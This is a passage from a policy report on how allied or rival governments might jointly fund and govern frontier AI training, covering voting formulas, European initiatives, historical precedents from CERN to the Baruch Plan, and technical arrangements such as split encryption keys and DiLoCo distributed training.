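The proposals rest on very different cost estimates. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster it runs on from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. If the cost of a run kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about $40 billion in 2030. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich mid-sized countries could pay for a $40 billion run every year or two, but they could not take part in a $1 trillion run without the United States, which would have a strong reason to want their money. The lower figure fits recent prices better. GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost about $2.1 billion at ordinary rental rates, so Forethought's forecast implies a nearly 500-fold rise in about four years.

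Forethought proposes that the project sell shares, with one formula setting costs, profits and votes. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models themselves would receive 10%, half divided equally and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, as successive training runs needed money.

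Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing the basic goals that developers train into it would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. The United States could also block it, because the other members would together hold 48% of the votes.

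Under this scheme, companies could own shares but not vote, so the treaty would have to fix the American vote at 52% whoever bought the shares. Otherwise, if companies bought the whole 23% and the project divided all the votes among the remaining shareholders, the American share of the vote would rise to about 68%, enough for a two-thirds majority. Only the separate count of founders would then restrain the United States.

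Belfield considers three other voting systems: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that depend partly on contributions, as at the World Bank. Each could produce deadlock or let others outvote the United States, and Belfield expects Washington to reject them all. More likely, the American government would decide and the allies could object or leave. In the F-35 programme, countries that paid more received more technology and earlier access to the aircraft. But the right to leave gives allies little protection if the chips are in the United States and the allies have already paid for them. They would have the most influence before each new cluster, when the project needed more money, so they have good reason to insist on paying in stages.

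Both plans leave the technical work to private companies. Belfield estimates that nationalising the leading American developers at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would bring years of lawsuits. A company would join more willingly if it could profit from the results. Forethought would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. That would attract companies, but it would also give whichever one won the contract an enormous advantage over the others.

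### Who owns the models, and who may train elsewhere

A member that has paid for a model wants to keep using it, even after a quarrel. The safest option for the project is to keep the weights in one place and let members send requests, but then whoever runs the servers can cut a member off. Belfield also describes licensing companies or agencies in each country to receive the weights, adapt the model and serve local users. An inspectorate would have to check that they did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. In Forethought's proposal, the project's nine founders would each hold part of an encrypted copy, and six of them would have to cooperate to unlock it.

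Without some limit on outside training, a joint project is just another competitor. Its members could assign it their second-best staff and keep their best ideas to themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore ban training runs outside MAGIC above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations and require cloud companies to stop customers who tried to exceed it. GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that limit, and GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 940 times the limit.

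A fixed limit would also weaken every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, after three years a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what once took more than 2 × 10²⁶, and regulators would have to lower the limit to about 5 × 10²¹ to rule out the same abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and said that the limit should fall over time. But a falling limit would restrict more and more ordinary businesses and universities, and each cut would need the agreement of governments under pressure to resist it.

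Belfield would use the supply of chips instead of a ban. Manufacturers would sell each new generation to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a time, and release it to everyone else when the next generation arrived. Private developers could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Forethought would impose a ban on members and offer other countries a deal. Those that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and their share of the 10%. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

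That bargain might persuade a country with no frontier developer, but China has several, and they are only months behind. If China refused, the members would have promised to stop their own outside projects while their main rival carried on. They could then slow down at a dangerous moment only for as long as their lead lasted. Forethought thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable, and wants much larger training runs partly to lengthen the lead, though it admits this would bring AGI sooner.

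### What Europe has begun to pool

European governments have started with a modest joint project. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers over the same period.

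The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the legal body that will run the project, and each country has yet to settle exactly what it will contribute, as Paperjam's *IA* reports. Most of the money committed so far is therefore private, although governments started the project.

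Over a year, 100 million chip-hours equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the number in the German supercomputer Jupiter. The cluster that xAI built in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025, roughly 18 times the 11,400. A leading developer such as OpenAI uses several such sites, which together had the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If EFAI's chips are also equivalent to H100s, it will have around 1% of what such a company had a year before EFAI's launch. Newer chips would raise EFAI's share, but the companies have also kept buying chips.

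The allocation would not support a frontier language model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million H100-hours at 25% efficiency, which is more than EFAI's yearly supply. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use more than ten years' supply. If EFAI spent a tenth of its compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, its largest yearly run would be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the size of GPT-4's. The private partners' €160 million a year is also small, about what Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

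Some of this mismatch is deliberate. The Élysée describes research beyond large language models that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. By that description, EFAI resembles a well-equipped scientific institute whose members hope to find a cheaper route to strong AI. It could succeed, and it would also keep some researchers from moving to California. But it does not carry out Abecassis and colleagues' plan to match the frontier, and its yearly budget is less than a twentieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary, even counting the donated chip time as money.

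The gigafactories, large computing centres for training AI, could supply far more. On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids to build them (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Loupia reports that the EU is offering €5 billion for up to seven sites, that 18 member states support the plan, and that the organisers hope to raise more than €30 billion in total (*IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, 2026). Most of the money would have to come from other sources. France plans to contribute about €100 million (Le Monde Informatique, *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*).

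Seven gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each would have at least 700,000 in total, about sixty times EFAI's allocation. That would be enough for a serious frontier programme if one team could use most of them. But each site will have its own investors, who will want paying customers, and those customers may well train separate models that duplicate one another. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories to be running by 2027, which now looks optimistic because bidding opened only in the middle of 2026.

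### Objections to one central project

Critics worry most about the power that a single project would give to whoever controls it. Belfield acknowledges that the allied partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against a single Western AGI project, largely because several developers can check each other, while the head of a monopoly could turn its systems against political opponents. Supporters reply that a coalition is safer than one government, because each member has reason to fear the others and will demand safeguards. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, each founding member could shut down the data centres. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but it is less convincing against the present arrangement of competing companies under law. Forethought itself counts concentration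 of power among its main hesitations about the proposal.

Shared control also takes time. The F-35 program ran late and over budget, and EFAI launched before its members had settled their contributions. A frontier project that took two years to agree on a budget would start with outdated plans. Contracting the work to an existing developer would reduce the delay, because governments would negotiate over money and safety rules and leave research decisions to the company. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept delay, because their laboratory is supposed to prove each model safe before it builds a stronger one. That reasoning holds only if there is a ban and rivals obey it. Otherwise, if an allied project moved slowly and China did not, the project would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

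A joint project among allies could also make the race worse. Belfield expects China to object to it, as it does to export controls, and to feel threatened if the models had military value. Forethought notes that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war to stop the United States from building AGI alone. China could make the same threats against the United States and eight allies. Belfield answers that an alliance would find it harder than one government to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack, because more people in more governments would have to know. That may reassure China about sudden moves, but it would do little to reassure a government that mainly fears permanent inferiority, because Belfield's plan would deliberately keep China behind by restricting its chips.

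Europe's plans carry less of this danger, at least at their present size. A laboratory with 1% of one American company's chips is too small to threaten anyone, and China could also read its open publications.

Other critics think an inspection agency should come before a joint project. Such an agency would let rivals check each other's training without pooling anything, and a ban on training outside the project would need one anyway. Ho and colleagues describe a body that would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. Belfield also proposes an agency, which would begin with joint tests by safety institutes and work up to trial inspections of data centres. The main counterargument is that governments need a reason to let inspectors in. Access to a joint project's models could be that reason, so the agency and the project might have to develop together.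 Ho and colleagues add that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

People who want to halt frontier training object to the very aim of a joint training project. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. On this view, an international project that pays for training runs ten times larger makes matters worse, however fair its voting rules. Hausenloy and colleagues partly agree. They want development outside the joint laboratory they propose to stop at once, because they think a dangerous model may do harm before anyone can test it, and they would let the laboratory itself continue only in small steps. Forethought, by contrast, would accept faster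 progress in return for developers who can stop when they need to. The disagreement is about whether a government coalition that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI would really stop, and there is no precedent to judge by.

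## Lessons from scientific projects shared by rivals

States that distrusted one another have shared expensive research since the 1950s, though no coalition has ever had to decide whether to stop building AGI. The best-known examples are CERN, the fusion experiment ITER, the International Space Station, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. The closest precedent for a monopoly on a dangerous technology is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal for international ownership of atomic energy. The same questions apply to all six: who joined or stayed out, who paid, how the members protected sensitive knowledge, what they got for their money, and whether they stopped repeating each other's work.

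### CERN and the Soviet accelerators

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in July 1953. They wanted accelerators, machines that fire subatomic particles at high energies to study what matter is made of, and few could have afforded a leading one alone. The treaty text, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Foreign Office, 1960), rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN must also try to avoid duplicating research in its members' laboratories. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

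The choice of equipment also helped. French planners wanted a nuclear reactor at the new laboratory, which would have excluded West Germany. According to Krige, in *CERN's early history revisited*, the American physicist Isidor Rabi wanted Germany to take part, in line with State Department policy, and so favoured a laboratory with only accelerators.

CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, and the original treaty capped any one state's share at 25%. At the start, Britain and France paid 23.84% each, West Germany 17.70% and Greece 0.97%. Each state had one vote, so the three largest contributors paid about 65% of the budget and held a quarter of the votes. They could accept this because losing a vote at CERN might mean losing an experiment but would not affect their armies or main industries.

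The Soviet Union stayed outside CERN. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, describes how CERN turned down an informal Soviet approach in 1955, when it had suspended new admissions. A Soviet deputy minister then argued that the United States would exploit CERN's results, and that paying for its machines would not guarantee access to them in a crisis. In March 1956 the Soviet Union, China and nine other socialist states founded a rival, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow.

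For the next two decades, laboratories in the two blocs kept overtaking each other. Dubna's accelerator reached 10 GeV (billion electronvolts, a measure of the particles' energy). CERN's reached 28 GeV by 1960, a Soviet machine at Serpukhov reached 76 in 1967, and the American laboratory now called Fermilab reached 200 in 1972. The rivals also traded access during this period, and three Dubna physicists spent six months in Geneva from July 1960. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply Serpukhov with equipment for extracting and sorting its particle beam. In return, CERN physicists could use the Serpukhov accelerator, then the most powerful in the world. Western export controls covered some of the parts, but Swiss officials interpreted the rules generously. The United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, which the Serpukhov staff had to replace.

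The terms of cooperation with the Soviets depended on who was ahead. CERN made economic concessions in 1967, when the Soviets had the best accelerator. By 1975 it was building a more powerful one and asked them for money. The Americans insisted on strict reciprocity. Under a 1970 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent seven scientists, with equipment, to the other's laboratory. Such exchanges are a better model for the United States and China than CERN itself, because each side kept its own programme and gained access to something it lacked. But they did little to reduce duplication, since both sides went on building accelerators.

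Physicists from both Cold War blocs had hoped to build a single "world accelerator". *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (Kolb and Hoddeson, 1992) traces how the idea failed. In May 1960 an American delegation left for the Soviet Union to discuss it, ten days after the Soviets had shot down an American spy plane, and the opportunity was lost. Another attempt failed in 1964, partly because the Soviets feared that supporting a shared machine would end their national programme. In 1983 American physicists took a design from international workshops and proposed a national machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, to regain the lead in their field.

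Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. A year later CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider, at a cost of 2.6 billion Swiss francs according to The Independent. In 1997 the United States, which no longer had a competing machine under construction, agreed to contribute $531 million. CERN's physicists used the new collider in 2012 to discover the Higgs boson, which its members had funded it to find.

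CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes on November 30, 2024, because of the invasion of Ukraine. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked there before the war. CERN and its partners have to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus 50 million francs for upgrades. CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, remains in force, but the two laboratories may not start new joint projects.

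### ITER and the price of learning by making

Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, suited Cold War rivals because nobody was close to selling it. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint project to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*, it was the last item on a long list of decisions. The scientists already knew each other well. Evgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who took the idea to Gorbachev, recalls in ITER's *Evgeny Velikhov* that both sides had experience from an earlier joint study called INTOR.

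ITER's partners started design work in 1988 and approved the final design in 2001, according to the project's *History*. They signed the treaty in 2006. By then the United States had left and returned, and China, South Korea and India had joined. AI developers could not wait 13 years for a design. That long ago, nobody had invented the transformer, the kind of network that today's language models are based on.

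Europe covers 45.6% of ITER's construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover 9.1% each. Every member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property. Members deliver about nine tenths of their contributions as finished parts instead of money, according to ITER. The organisation gives each part a fixed value in its own accounting unit, so a member pays the extra cost if its factories overspend.

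Several ITER members often make the same part. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the reactor's steel chamber, and Europe made five, delivering its last in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Japan wound nine of the 19 coils in one set of magnets, and Europe wound the others. One factory could have made each part more cheaply, but every member wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. ITER thus ended some duplication in research but deliberately created more in manufacturing. Members of a joint AI project would probably make similar demands, such as a share of the data centres and engineering jobs for each country. These demands would increase the coordination cost K in the savings formula for pooled AI research.

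Europe once estimated its share of ITER's construction at €6.6 billion. By October 2025, EU auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). Inflation accounts for part of the increase, and the two estimates may not cover exactly the same work. In 2024 ITER delayed the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and its own closing date by 17 years, to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. The reactor has yet to produce any fusion. Any first machine of its kind would have run into trouble, but ITER's structure made matters worse because parts from different factories have to fit together and members can change their contributions only by a unanimous vote.

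ITER's members also continue to run their own programmes. France, the host country, launched a ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). In December the European Commission set out plans to have rules and finance ready by 2034 for Europe's first commercial fusion plants. China is building its own experimental reactor in Hefei. Members could share everything while fusion had no commercial value, but they are preparing to compete as it gets closer to the market.

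### The space station: one rival inside, another outside

Reagan announced an American space station in 1984, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners, partly to compete with the Soviet Union. By 1993 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia could not afford its planned Mir-2 station, and the American project had survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. The United States invited Russia to join to save money, use Russia's long experience of running stations and give Russian rocket engineers a reason not to work for Iran or other states. Fifteen governments signed the final agreement in January 1998.

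The partners in the International Space Station exchange very little money and settle most debts by barter, such as a launch in return for equipment. Each builds, owns and controls its own modules. This protects secrets, because engineers need to know how two modules connect but not how the other side designed its rocket. Outside the Russian segment, the partners divide crew time, power and shared running costs by formula. The United States has 76.6%, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. The European Space Agency has put the total cost at about €100 billion over some thirty years. The partners have kept crews in orbit continuously since November 2000 and have run thousands of experiments.

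The International Space Station ended a duplication between rivals. Parts designed for Mir-2 became the core of the Russian section, and neither the United States nor Russia built a separate station. But Russia joined after it had stopped competing, when it needed the money. It also gained a good deal of bargaining power, because only Russia could carry crews to the station between the Space Shuttle's retirement in 2011 and 2020. The price NASA paid for a seat rose above $80 million.

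China was never a member of the International Space Station partnership. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special approval. China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished the basic three-module structure in 2022. The Chinese leadership had approved a plan for a station in 1992, so the American law did not cause China to build one. But the law removed any chance of merging the two projects, and it did not keep China from acquiring the technology.

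The International Space Station partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine, as did Russia's membership of ITER, despite EU sanctions (Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026)). The station's other partners relied on Russian engines to keep it in orbit, and the Russian section relied on American solar power, whereas CERN could replace Russia's contribution for a modest sum. If AI powers wanted a joint project to survive a crisis, they could require each member to supply something essential. But any member could then stop the project, and a government that expected a war would hesitate to depend on its enemy's chips.

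### Intelsat and the limits of a commercial monopoly

Of these projects, Intelsat most resembles a business. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries agreed to own one global system of communications satellites. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had authorised in 1962, ran the system and held 61% of the shares. The founders set each country's share by forecasting its international telephone traffic, and weighted votes by share. The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" takes its weighted votes and American majority from this arrangement.

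The members had a working satellite within eight months because Comsat had ordered Early Bird before the agreement. It went into orbit in April 1965 with 240 telephone circuits. Governments joined a programme that a capable company had already started, whereas ITER's members designed theirs together. Members also didn't need to share sensitive knowledge. They bought a service and built ground stations, while American companies kept most of the know-how for satellites and rockets. This arrangement resembles selling access to an AI model while keeping its weights on the developer's servers.

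American dominance was temporary. Rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s. The United States accepted this because it still had a profitable system and the technical lead. It might be less willing to let its share of an AGI project fall, since control of AGI could matter far more than control of telephone circuits.

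Intelsat required its members to consult it before using a separate international system. The United States went further when France and Germany built a satellite, Symphonie, but had no rocket to launch it. NASA agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they used it for experiments and did not sell its services. The dispute strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later took much of the launch market from American companies. A joint AI project that withheld chips from outsiders to protect its monopoly could likewise give them a stronger reason to build their own chip industry.

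The Soviet Union had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had almost no votes in Intelsat. It announced a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971, with one vote for each country. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and the Soviet Union in 1991, the year it dissolved. The American military also stayed out. The Pentagon considered using Comsat's satellites in 1964 but chose to build its own, partly because foreign governments would have had a say in the shared ones. Intelsat removed much of the duplication in Western telephone links but left separate Soviet and military systems in place.

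### The Human Genome Project and free data

The US government began the Human Genome Project in October 1990, expecting to spend about $3 billion over fifteen years to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. All the laboratories pooled their data, but each government or charity paid for its own laboratories, so the members never had to agree on a common budget.

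The Human Genome Project was easy to divide because DNA comes in separate lengths called chromosomes. The Sanger Centre in Britain read about a third of the genome, including all of chromosome 20. Japanese and German groups led the work on chromosome 21. China joined in 1999 and read 1% of the genome, near one end of chromosome 3. It was far behind the other members, but its scientists learned methods that they later used to build one of the world's largest sequencing industries.

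In February 1996 the leaders of the main laboratories sequencing the human genome met in Bermuda and agreed to release every stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and to claim no patents on the raw sequence. These rules helped the laboratories trust the division of labour. A laboratory could leave chromosome 21 to others because it knew it would see their results almost immediately, and everyone could see which laboratories had fallen behind.

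The rules also helped an outside company, Celera, which Craig Venter founded in 1998 to read the genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to it. Celera could download the public data every night, but the public laboratories could not see Celera's. They responded by bringing forward their first draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years early. Celera repeated a lot of work, but the competition almost certainly sped up the public project.

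Celera restricted the use of some genes it had sequenced until the public project sequenced them too. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with ones that had been public from the start. She found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes, so the temporary restrictions had lasting effects.

A training run is much harder to divide in this way, because every weight in a model depends on the others. Other AI work is easier to divide. For example, countries could each clean data in their own languages or study different safety problems, and publish the results on a fixed schedule. As with the Bermuda rules, a developer outside the arrangement could use everything its members published without contributing anything. Governments have also become more cautious about sharing even genetic data. Since April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health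 has barred institutions in China and several other countries from its restricted databases of human genetic information.

### The Baruch Plan

None of the five projects involved sharing a decisive weapon, but in 1946 the United States proposed to share control of one. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Nations would need its licence for harmless uses such as medical research. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop nations that ran dangerous plants from building bombs in secret. Because only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, any mine run by a nation would be a clear warning. Ho and colleagues list this body among the precedents for their Frontier AI Collaborative.

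Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on June 14. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko reversed the order in the Soviet counter-proposal. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then discuss inspection. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without them.

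The United States was ahead and the Soviet Union behind, and each asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their only advantage before they could check what the Soviets were doing.

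Neither side behaved as if it expected the negotiations to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way. It was also buying uranium from the Belgian Congo under secret wartime contracts. Hof and colleagues recount that when Belgium asked for scientific cooperation in return, Secretary of State George Marshall at first replied that American law forbade it. If the United States would not share atomic research with an ally that supplied its uranium, the Soviets had reason to doubt how much it would share with them.

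The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, built with the help of stolen designs. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. But its failure shows how hard it is to agree on a monopoly when the follower expects to catch up soon. China is in a similar position in AI today.

### When the analogies hold

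These cases differ from AI and from one another in ways that affect whether rivals can share.

| | Commercial value | Military use | Speed of the field | Could a member copy the product? | When rivals joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CERN** | Very low | Slight, and barred by treaty | Several years per machine | Results, yes; accelerators only at great cost | The Soviets traded access while competing |
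| **ITER** | Decades away | Slight | Decades | Designs, yes; each reactor costs billions | While competing, but before anyone had a product |
| **Space station** | Low | Rockets resemble missiles | Years | Only at great cost | Russia after the Soviet collapse; China never |
| **Intelsat** | High | Moderate | New satellites every few years | Members bought a service | China in 1977, the Soviet Union in 1991 |
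| **Human Genome Project** | High for drug companies | Slight | Faster once Celera entered | Yes, free of charge | China joined from far behind; Celera stayed out |
| **Baruch Plan** | Uncertain | Decisive | Second bomb maker within four years | Designs, yes; uranium, no | The Soviets refused while catching up |
| **Joint frontier AI model** | Very high | High and growing | Months | Weights and methods, almost free | China is months behind and still competing |

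Unlike most of the successful projects, a joint AI model would be easy to copy. CERN could exclude Russian institutes in 2024 because its collider stayed in Geneva. A country that left a joint AI laboratory with a copy of the weights could keep using and improving the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner can restrict access to physical chips much more easily than to data, algorithms or trained models. A shared computing centre therefore resembles an accelerator more than a shared model does. Keeping the model's weights on guarded servers would narrow the difference by making them harder to copy.

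AI's military value is a further obstacle. CERN's founders could exclude military work by choosing a branch of physics with few military uses, and the Pentagon could build its own satellites. A frontier model has many uses, so a rule against military research would not make it harmless. CERN's rule would work better for narrower systems, such as weather-forecasting models.

High commercial value does not by itself prevent sharing. Telephone companies had a reason to cooperate in Intelsat because an international call needs a company at each end. AI companies can serve their customers without one another, so they would give up more by joining a shared project. AI's rapid progress would be less of an obstacle if governments hired an existing developer instead of designing a project from nothing. Intelsat is the more encouraging precedent here because its first satellite launched eight months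 after its agreement, whereas ITER took 21 years to get from summit to treaty.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Russia joined the space station after its own plans had collapsed, and the United States paid for part of CERN's collider after cancelling its own. ITER is the main exception, since its founders were still rivals, but none of them had a product to lose. China's AI developers trail the American leaders by months and have no comparable reason to give up their own projects. If they fell several years behind, China would have more reason to join, but the United States would have less to gain from their work. The United States might then invite China for other reasons, as it invited Russia in 1993 partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from building missiles for other countries.

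Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and projects that governments built are better remembered than the many that were only discussed. Still, the cases suggest that the United States and China could more easily share computing for ordinary science, or safety research on older models, than a frontier model. A joint frontier model would combine Intelsat's commercial value with the military importance of the atomic bomb, and each partner could copy it almost as easily as a DNA sequence. None of the five successful projects faced all three problems at once.

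## Training one model among parties that do not trust each other

How easily a partner could copy a joint model depends on where the chips are and who can reach them. The parties could put all the chips in one guarded building and lock the weights so that no member can take them alone. Or each party could keep its chips at home and train the model jointly with the others over long-distance lines. Experiments since 2023 show that long-distance training works, but no rival states have publicly tried either layout.

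### One guarded site

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs a very large site if it all happens in one place. At 25% efficiency, it takes about a billion H100-hours, or five months on the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts Anthropic's New Carlisle site, then one of the largest, at about that size. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, xAI's Memphis site had 350 megawatts of power and was due to grow to 1.5 gigawatts, nearly as much as a giant aluminium smelter in Bahrain.

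Few countries that the United States and China might both accept as host have that much power to spare. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore, but its data centres had a total capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts in 2024.

The host country also controls the police, roads and power line. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the owner of foreign computers can copy a user's data and algorithms, tamper with the model or cut off access, though they think better security inside the chips could reduce the danger. A small neutral host would have less use for a stolen model than a rival power, but it would be less able to resist a large neighbour.

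The site would also need spare chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faulty chips or memory. American export rules cover most of the best chips, so the United States could block replacements wherever the site was. The other parties would therefore want spares stored there before the run began.

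Staff from all the parties would have to work at the training site, partly to watch one another. The rules could require two people from different parties to approve each change to the training program, and forbid anyone to enter the machine rooms alone. These rules protect the model's weights better than they protect the training methods, because an engineer who has worked on a frontier run for a year remembers which data helped and which settings failed, and can use that knowledge at home.

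A single site has one security advantage: very little data needs to leave it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes. If the only line out of the building carried 10 megabits per second, leaking the weights through it would take over 18 days, yet the same line could carry text answers to several thousand users at once. Guards would still have to search people, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 2 terabytes.

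### Splitting the key

The site can encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among the parties. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any k of n holders recover the key, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7 and three of five parties must agree. A program picks a random curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each party one point on it. Party 1 gets 12, party 2 gets 23, and the others get 40, 63 and 92. Any three points determine the curve and therefore its starting value. For example, parties 1, 2 and 3 can compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because curves with many different starting values pass through them. Real systems use keys of nearly 80 digits and a form of arithmetic that gives two parties no information about the key.

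With a 3-of-5 split, any three of the five parties can unlock the weights, and two shares can be lost without losing access to the model. But no single party has a veto. If the United States, China and three neutral states each held a share, the United States and two neutral states could unlock the weights without China. To give both powers a veto, the site could encrypt the weights twice, with two different keys. One key would require both the American and Chinese shares, and the other would require two of the three neutral shares. Either power could then lock everyone out permanently by destroying its share.

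A split key protects only the stored copy. While the model is training or answering questions, the chips hold its weights in usable form, and someone who can tamper with the machines may be able to copy the weights. Some recent Nvidia chips can encrypt the data that passes in and out of them and sign a report on the software they run. A project could release the key only to machines whose signed report shows they are running an approved program. China would then have to trust an American company's signature, so its engineers would probably insist on taking some of the chips apart.

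### Training across borders with DiLoCo

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their results before the next step begins. Inside one building, averaging takes a fraction of a second.

Exchanging results between countries is far slower. For the trillion-weight model, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips work for only 10 seconds in every 170.

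DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes these exchanges much rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *DiLoCo*, building on methods for training models across many phones. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, usually 500 in the original experiments. An optimiser, the program that decides how far to move each weight, works as it would in ordinary training.
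3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends only the net change.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

For example, if a weight starts the round at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.30, the average change is +0.20, so plain averaging would set the weight to 1.20. The second optimiser also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so it moves the weight further if recent changes have pointed the same way. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than plain averaging.

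At ten seconds a step, 500 steps take 83 minutes. If the sites then spend 160 seconds exchanging results, the chips are busy 97% of the time, compared with 6% when the sites exchange results after every step.

The 2023 experiments were small, with models of 60 million to 400 million weights. DiLoCo trained a 150-million-weight model across eight simulated sites to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Ordinary training in smaller batches reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time and bandwidth, but a slower run at one site produces a somewhat better model from the same data.

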